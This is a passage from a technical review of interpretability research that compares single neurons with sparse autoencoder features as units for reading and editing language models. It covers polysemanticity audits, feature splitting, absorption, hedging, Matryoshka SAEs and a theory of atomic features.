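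PRISM always makes five groups, so five descriptions are not evidence of five meanings. To test the descriptions, the researchers generated new texts to fit each one and measured how often these activated the neuron more than ordinary texts did, with 0.5 as the chance level. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the mean over all five was only 0.65. For descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the best scored 0.65 on average and the mean was 0.52. At least one description per neuron usually captured something real, but some of the others may have resulted from the forced split into five groups.

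*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the view that polysemanticity is widespread. It uses a team of AI agents to divide a neuron's activations into groups and revise each description against the neuron's actual outputs. The revised descriptions predict those outputs better than explanations written in one pass. This shows that a one-pass explanation often misses part of what a neuron responds to, but the missing part may still be related to the rest.

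### A second look at the image neurons

Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and started the GPT-2 project at OpenAI. In October 2026, after he had joined the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that the field, including himself, had misread its best-known examples.

The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels push its output the other way. Older visualisations hid this because they raised the neuron's output by any available means and picked up whiskers and fur from the many animal pictures in the training data. Cammarata's team made the artificial images follow activation patterns that real images produce, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most.

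The "dog" neurons in the car circuit turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides. Cars and dogs both fit that description, and the signal feeds the parts of the network that classify each. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses the combination that supposedly stored "car". The car circuit was the only circuit of this kind that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

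An image network could reasonably have a V-shape detector, so the neuron is no longer good evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The neuron has one meaning, but V shapes are part of both cats and cars, so it still doesn't help someone change how the network treats cats without affecting cars.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the retrained network were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds. The comparison across sizes is stronger evidence than reinterpreting old neurons because it tests what happens when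 a network has less capacity. If superposition were the main cause of mixed neurons, those in smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things.

### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually learns during training to detect more things, each related to something it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an image example in which a neuron starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

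Recursive generalization differs from superposition in which features it predicts will share a neuron. Under superposition, a network puts two features on one neuron because they seldom occur together, so knowing one of them helps a researcher little in guessing the other. Under recursive generalization, a new feature is likely to resemble something the neuron already detects. Researchers can check the order in which a neuron acquired its features by saving copies of the network during training. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and found that they had expanded to detect things similar to what they already detected.

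The explanation needs some care, because a few plausible steps can connect almost any two things. A convincing test would have people rate the paths that neurons actually took and equally long paths between randomly chosen concepts, without knowing which was which. The history makes little difference for editing. Silencing the neuron to stop the model from recognising "diy" also affects "do it yourself", which may be welcome. Losing the model's recognition of broccoli along with rapeseed would be harder to accept.

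### What 90% of neuron poles means

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few things close to it. About 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. The neurons in this model, as in many recent ones, multiply two weighted sums of the hidden state:

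$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the output strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive output adds the neuron's fixed output vector, $w$, to the hidden state, and a negative one subtracts it.

Counting poles separately makes neurons look more like they carry one meaning than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to legal text with a positive output and to recipes with a negative one has two poles with one role each. Lecomte and colleagues trained toy networks in which two features landed on the same neuron with opposite signs by accident. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean that about 81% of neurons had one main role at each sign, and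 those two roles could still be unrelated. The V-shape neuron is closer to having one meaning because its poles are opposites on one scale.

Adding a neuron's output vector $w$ also can't control its poles separately, because it pushes towards what the positive pole contributes and away from what the negative pole contributes. An editor wants both effects when the poles are V shapes and round shapes, but when they are legal text and recipes, one of the effects would be a side effect.

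### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical follow-up by Cammarata's colleagues, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest outputs for each token (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

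This is a good reason to judge a neuron mainly by its strong activations. But weak activations may still matter for a rare skill, which would contribute little to a loss averaged over a lot of text.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output. They grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

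They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's topic. It seldom mentions Colorado, for example, so even the description "something about the American West" would do fairly well.

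The simulation test is harder. Removing a neuron damages the network's predictions, so the researchers measured how much of that damage they could repair with outputs that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the rest of the network uses.

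The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which confirms that they had found a real trigger for each of those neurons. This doesn't rule out a second, unrelated trigger, since knowing one is enough to write such a text.

### What a neuron adds to the hidden state

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One neuron in layer 28 is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. The neuron does this when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector.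 An earlier automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read output vectors. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much a small change to each number in one vector changes each number in a later vector. Researchers average the Jacobians from many token positions to get one matrix per layer. They use this matrix to translate a vector inside the model into a list of tokens that the vector makes more likely.

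By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

The figure depends on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which describes an improved version, reports that some token positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. A list of tokens also shows names and topics better than it shows grammar. If a neuron promoted "John" and also marked the word as a subject, the list might show only "John".

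Shone and Dunlap's result is also compatible with the older findings about polysemantic neurons, because it answers a different question. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly asked what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap asked what it contributes. The John neuron has two meanings by the older test and one by theirs. (Whether a neuron for a word's form can separate the word's senses is a further problem.)

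### How many neurons a model needs

The Goodfire sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters to see whether the figure holds more widely. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

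In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
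| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still low compared with the share in the dense Gemma models.

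The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, each neuron there receives input from only a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

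This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token and each could still have only one function. But it makes the 90% less reassuring. If the largest Gemma 3 model had the 1% rate of double contributions that Shone and Dunlap give as a rough upper figure, up to 2,900 of the neurons it needs for a single token would each add two unrelated concepts. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

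### What counts as one meaning

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use different thresholds for which activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each neuron has one topic if only its strong activations count, but the weak ones add related subjects, which a strict rater might count as separate meanings.

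PRISM and Goodfire also select activations differently. PRISM ranks 512-token texts by the neuron's average output, which favours texts with many moderate activations over texts with a single strong one. A neuron that activates strongly at one word in a long text could therefore seem vague under PRISM's method and precise under Goodfire's. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their output is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Goodfire's choice is better justified if the aim is to understand what the model does, because it follows the activations that most affect the model's output.

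Mistakes in the tools can also make a neuron seem to have more meanings than it does. Some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat". The neuron was helping to predict that word, but the tool did not detect this because it analyzed only earlier text.

No threshold settles what a single concept is. Related idioms in two languages could count as one concept or two. Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping activations according to how the network uses them and treating similarity between the texts as secondary. This is a sensible way to study computation, but it makes their results hard to compare with earlier ones, because a neuron for V shapes or for "John" passes their test but not the earlier one.

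Cammarata thinks the exact score matters little and gives the 90% mainly because early reviewers wanted a number. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. It is fairly safe to conclude that most strong activations in these models have an understandable cause. Asking how many neurons have exactly one meaning is less useful, because the answer depends on what counts as one meaning.

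### Whether a readable neuron allows a clean edit

Adjusting a neuron changes one factor alone only if the neuron has enough influence to change the answer and other answers don't depend on it. A neuron that people can describe may not meet both conditions.

A single neuron often doesn't control whether a model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls it. But changing all these neurons will probably affect other facts, because the model is likely to use neurons for related concepts elsewhere. If recalling that Paris is in France involved neurons for France, French and Europe, changing them could also alter what the model writes about Lyon.

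The John neuron is easy to interpret and has one output, but silencing it affects two subjects. If someone silences it to make the model forget the name of the password-cracking program, the model also loses some of its support for "John" as the author of the Gospel.

Side effects can occur even if every neuron has a single meaning and a single use, because all neurons add their vectors to the same hidden states, which have far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that we should expect superposition in these hidden states, since they need the compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's MLP weights into components and found fewer active components than neurons. If the neurons held many more features than there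 are neurons, we would expect more active components than neurons.

The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token, but its hidden states have only 640 numbers, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Strengthening one neuron therefore also shifts the hidden state along the output vectors of many others.

One advantage of a neuron over an ordinary steering vector is that its gate limits where it acts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Doubling a neuron's output changes the hidden state only where the neuron is already active, while adding its output vector at every token ignores the gate. Doubling is therefore safer for unrelated text, but it can't introduce a concept where the neuron is inactive.

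In tests, the output vectors of selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These are good results for a method that needs no training. But matching other steering methods does not show that a neuron isolates one meaning, because those methods have side effects too.

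Groups of neurons may offer finer control than single neurons, because a combination can fit a target concept more closely than any one neuron does. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations into combinations of neurons that tend to represent recognisable concepts. Steering with these combinations worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features or with the difference between two average activations. More specific concepts are built by adding neurons to the combinations for broader ones, so the neurons used to steer one concept often contribute to others.

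## Sparse autoencoders and the features they learn

Combinations of neurons can fit a concept more closely than single neurons do, but someone has to find the right combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for useful directions automatically, often in the hidden state, whose coordinates are arbitrary. It is a second network that learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. If hidden states are sums of a few feature directions, the dictionary might recover those directions without anyone listing the features first. In practice, many SAE features are easy to describe but don't quite match their descriptions, which can spoil edits that rely on them.

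### How the algorithm works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the hidden state $h$ into a list of activations $f$, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the hidden state:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each SAE feature has one activation, $f_i$, and one direction, $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. There are usually many more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B.

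With so many directions, an SAE could copy the hidden state perfectly by using thousands of them at once, which would explain nothing. Training therefore minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases the loss for every nonzero activation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. TopK SAEs have no such penalty. They keep the $k$ largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK, a common variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more SAE features than others. In either case, researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active SAE features per token.

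A small example has hidden states of two numbers and a dictionary of four directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These are the two opposite pairs that the toy network learned at 80% sparsity. The encoder uses the same four directions without offsets. For $h = (0.9, 0.2)$ the weighted sums are 0.9, −0.9, 0.2 and −0.2, and the ReLU turns them into activations of 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0. The decoder returns exactly (0.9, 0.2). With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, all of it from the penalty. A TopK rule with $k = 1$ would keep only the 0.9 and leave a squared error of 0.04.

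The L1 penalty makes training favour activations slightly smaller than those that reconstruct the input exactly. An encoder offset of −0.05 lowers the activations to 0.85 and 0.15, which adds 0.005 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.01.

### Reading and steering

Reading an SAE feature's activation is like using a linear probe with a cut-off at zero, except that the SAE is trained without labels. Researchers find out what the feature detects afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

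Steering uses the decoder direction. To change the activation of SAE feature $i$ from $f_i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, researchers compute

$$h' = h + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the SAE feature's contribution, and setting it to the feature's value on another input gives an interchange intervention. Because the formula edits $h$ directly, it preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The encoder and decoder correspond respectively to the probe and the storage direction that Garg and colleagues distinguish, so an edit along $d_i$ also affects any SAE feature whose encoder direction is not orthogonal to $d_i$.

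### First results

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small Pythia models. They scored each SAE feature by how well a description from GPT-4 predicted its activations, the method OpenAI had used to score neurons in GPT-2 XL. In the early layers, SAE features scored far better than single coordinates, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished by the last. Scores also varied a lot within a layer. Among the first five SAE features in layer 1, one for the digit 5 scored 0.57, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

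Cunningham and colleagues also tested editing the model's activations, using sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives somebody a snack. They swapped in feature activations from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. This moved the model's predictions towards that version with fewer swaps than were needed when using principal components.

In one study, an SAE feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next. But it missed some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which other features covered. Editing any one of these features would therefore leave some apostrophes unaffected.

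In the same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar work on a small transformer and found SAE features for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The comparison between neurons and SAE features in the previous section comes from that paper.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features in Gemma 2-2B separated concepts better than the hidden state's coordinates did. They took the 80 most active units of each kind for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the selected coordinates were common to all four, against about 18% of the selected SAE features. On texts from 14 topics, a score for how well a unit's activations separate the topics was 0.405 for coordinates and 0.680 for a dictionary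 of about 65,000 features. Coordinates are a weak baseline, since a rotation would change them all. The score also favours units that are rarely active, because it counts a unit as perfectly separable if it is active for only one topic.

Fereidouni and colleagues' editing results are more mixed. When they weakened each activation in proportion to how typical it was of the unwanted concept, SAE features gave a more selective edit than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero, SAE features were more selective in only 19.

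### Splitting

The apostrophes are an example of feature splitting, in which several narrow SAE features replace a broad one. A small dictionary may have one SAE feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate SAE features for commas, full stops and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the SAE features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent what the smaller dictionary already covered, but more sparsely.

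Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one SAE feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who knows about both can edit them together, but this is harder if a feature has split into dozens of pieces, or if nobody knows how many there are.

A related problem affects features that are independent of each other. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have directions at a right angle and are both active at strength 1. Two separate SAE features incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single "red triangle" feature with a direction of length 1 can produce the same hidden state with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41. These combined features take up space in the dictionary, because ten colours and ten shapes have 100 combinations, so a larger dictionary has more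 room for them. An edit to "red triangle" changes colour and shape at once.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general SAE feature remains but has exceptions that are missing from its description. Chanin and colleagues found this in SAE features for the first letter of a word. Let $s$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction for the word "short". The hidden state is $s + w$ for "short", since it also starts with S, and $s$ for other S words.

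| | Clean SAE | SAE with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction, "starts with S" | $s$ | $s - w$ |
| Decoder direction, "starts with S" | $s$ | $s$ |
| Encoder direction, "short" | $w$ | $w$ |
| Decoder direction, "short" | $w$ | $w + s$ |
| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every word perfectly, but the one with absorption activates one feature for "short", while the clean one activates two. Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete. Their calculation allows the decoder direction $w + s$ to be longer than 1. If all directions must have length 1, the activation on "short" rises to 1.41, which is still less than the clean SAE's total of 2.

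They found the same pattern in layer 3 of Gemma 2-2B. SAE feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's activations that are correct with the share of cases it catches.) But it was inactive on "short". SAE feature 1085, which detects variants of that word, was active. The direction of 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for 6510. However, its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state.

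Chanin and colleagues found that removing feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After they subtracted the probe's direction from 1085, removing the remainder had no significant effect. Someone editing the model could therefore set feature 6510 to zero without changing how it spells "short", whereas setting 1085 to zero would remove the word along with its first letter.

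Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the measurement counted only cases in which the general SAE feature was completely inactive and a single other feature fired in its place. When the strength of the general feature varied in a toy model, its SAE feature often stayed weakly active, with an activation of 0.22 where it should have been 1.

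### Hedging

A smaller dictionary is less prone to absorption but more prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that if a dictionary has too few directions to represent two correlated features separately, training mixes some of the missing feature into the other's direction.

In the simplest case, an SAE has a single feature to represent two real features, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Feature 1 occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 10%. If the SAE direction matches feature 1 exactly, it reconstructs the inputs with feature 1 alone perfectly but misses feature 2 entirely, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning the direction about 17 degrees towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.07, because the SAE reconstructs inputs with both features much better and those with feature 1 alone only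 slightly worse. A stronger L1 penalty does not help here, because the mixed SAE feature is active on the same inputs as the clean one.

Features that tend to exclude each other also cause hedging, and the learned direction then includes the missing feature with a negative sign. In a toy model with two independent features, the learned direction did not mix the two.

Hedging occurs when an SAE direction includes parts of features that have no direction of their own. To measure it in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 SAE features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old directions had included parts of features that the new ones now represented, they should lose those parts. The researchers compared the change in the old directions with what they would expect for random directions and with a copy trained equally long without the additions. For Gemma 2-2B, hedging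 was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer SAE features, but still present at the largest size, 65,536. When they added a single SAE feature to one dictionary, it detected links to style sheets in web pages. The existing SAE feature that changed most was for "rel", an attribute that such links contain.

Almost every SAE trained on a language model probably has some hedging, because features are often correlated and even very large dictionaries seem to miss some of them. Steering with a hedged direction adds a little of each correlated feature along with the intended one.

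### Nested dictionaries and what they gain

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by training several dictionaries inside one. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{m\in M}\|h-\hat h_m\|^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ SAE features only, and $M$ is a list of sizes, for instance 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first 128 have to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can on their own, so they tend to represent general concepts. If "starts with S" is among them and "short" is not, leaving a gap at "short" makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse. In an ordinary SAE of 1,000 features, trained on a small model of children's stories, the SAE feature for female words was inactive on the name "Lily". Nesting discourages gaps of this kind.

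Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures in *SAEBench*. One measure comes close to testing whether an SAE can change one meaning alone. They train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biased data, in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then set about 20 SAE features associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the gain that training on unbiased data would give. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and a classifier trained on unbiased data would reach 90%, the score is 0.5.

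At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures. They led other designs by around 30 to 40% on gender removal and absorption. They were also the only design that got better at separating concepts as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, while most others got worse. In exchange, they reconstructed hidden states slightly less well. The advantage on gender removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because the smaller model represents such concepts less clearly.

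The small inner dictionaries are also the most prone to hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect SAE features. In Gemma 2-2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but no single weight suited every feature.

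An SAE that scores better than other SAEs can still do worse on a task than a different method. Karvonen and colleagues note that other methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. None of the public SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested detected first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe.

### The random seed and the unexplained remainder

Training starts from random directions, and researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. An edit that depends on a feature in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE of the same kind. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful SAE features from one run to the next.

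Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss of their SAEs stopped improving early, while the decoder directions were still near their random starting points. This may partly explain why SAEs with different starting points can learn different dictionaries with similar losses. If small adjustments to random directions are enough for a good reconstruction, each SAE can stay close to the directions it started with.

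SAEs also leave part of the hidden state unexplained. In tests on Gemma 2-2B by Korznikov and colleagues, a trained SAE accounted for 85% of the variance. The remainder is more than noise, and other researchers found that part of it could not be predicted linearly. Researchers who edit one SAE feature and keep the remainder also keep any trace of the concept in it, while discarding the remainder changes the hidden state in ways they did not intend. Features that need more than one dimension, such as weekdays, are a further difficulty for SAEs.

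### Comparisons with random directions

If an SAE has found the model's features, it should do much better than one with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three kinds of restricted SAE. In one, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions did. In the third, decoder directions could move, but their cosine with the random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. These restricted SAEs came surprisingly close to fully trained ones:

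| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with few SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts about entities such as cities | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The SAEs with random parts still learned their other parts from data, and the reconstruction score of 0.79 came from the version whose decoder could move. Each decoder direction in that version had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to some feature can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far above what is typical for unrelated directions. The restricted SAEs could therefore learn a good deal. Still, at least 64% of each direction's squared length remained random, and this barely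 affected the test scores, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

As a different check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained language model. Descriptions of these SAEs' features scored only slightly worse than descriptions of features from the trained model's SAEs. But the trained model's SAEs were clearly better at detecting labelled concepts and removing gender. So the results of some tests do depend on what the model has learned, even if those tests cannot confirm individual directions.

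Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial hidden states generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the feature directions, counting a cosine above 0.8 as recovery. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

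This is a demanding test, with few dimensions to spare. By Garg and colleagues' formula for nonlinear decoding, $k\log(m/k)$, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions, up to a constant factor. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the information was recoverable and that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering it.

### The case for atomic features

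Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of this instability is compatible with one correct dictionary existing. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is a sum of directions from a fixed dictionary of $M$ "atoms", with at most $K$ active at a time and none with a negative strength. The directions must also be distinct enough that no two combinations of up to $K$ atoms produce the same vector. The pentagon from the toy model would fail this condition with $K = 2$, because features 1 and 3 together give the same state as feature 2 alone.

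From this they prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose there are a million atoms and at most 50 are active at once. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions can describe every representation exactly with fewer than 50 active directions. A dictionary with fewer than a million directions must sometimes use at least 100 at once. The theorem assumes that every combination of 50 atoms occurs, in enough different strengths. Language routinely breaks this assumption. For example, the word "short" never occurs without a first letter S.

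Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word that means "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two appear apart often enough.

Real SAEs are much too small to hold every atom, so the theory also needs a claim about incomplete dictionaries. The recovery principle says that an SAE with $m$ directions, suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers the most common atoms first. It guarantees recovery of an atom that is active with probability $p_i$ if

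$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the summed probability of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should then keep these atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary four times as large is sure to recover only twice as many. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations. The theory also fits the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs recovered mainly the common features.

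On this view, splitting can disappear as dictionaries grow. A very small dictionary has one direction for a whole family, such as words that begin with "a". A medium one has directions that each mix the general atom with a specific one, such as "a" with "ab", so no single SAE feature covers the whole family. A large enough dictionary can represent the general atom and the specific ones separately. A further theorem covers such families, but it guarantees only SAE features that are active on the right inputs, and their directions may still differ from the atoms.

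### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072, on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Llama-based model had a match in every larger dictionary. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

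They then trained SAEs of size 16,384 on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one collection to another. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the texts is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

The tests of hierarchies used word beginnings, places and biological species. On average, SAEs detected both general and specific categories best at the two largest sizes. As predicted, detection of the prefix "a" fell and then recovered as SAE size increased. At size 2,048, the SAE feature for "a" detected only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because other SAE features responded to the others instead. At size 131,072, it detected 95% and 93%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more features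 to be active in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that excessive sparsity causes much of the splitting.

This may also explain part of the conflict with *SAEBench*, where most designs separated concepts less well as their dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active SAE features from 32 to 128 as they enlarged their dictionaries. The L1 penalty in Chanin and colleagues' proof always rewards absorption, but a TopK rule with enough active SAE features does not. But nobody knows in advance the right number for a real model.

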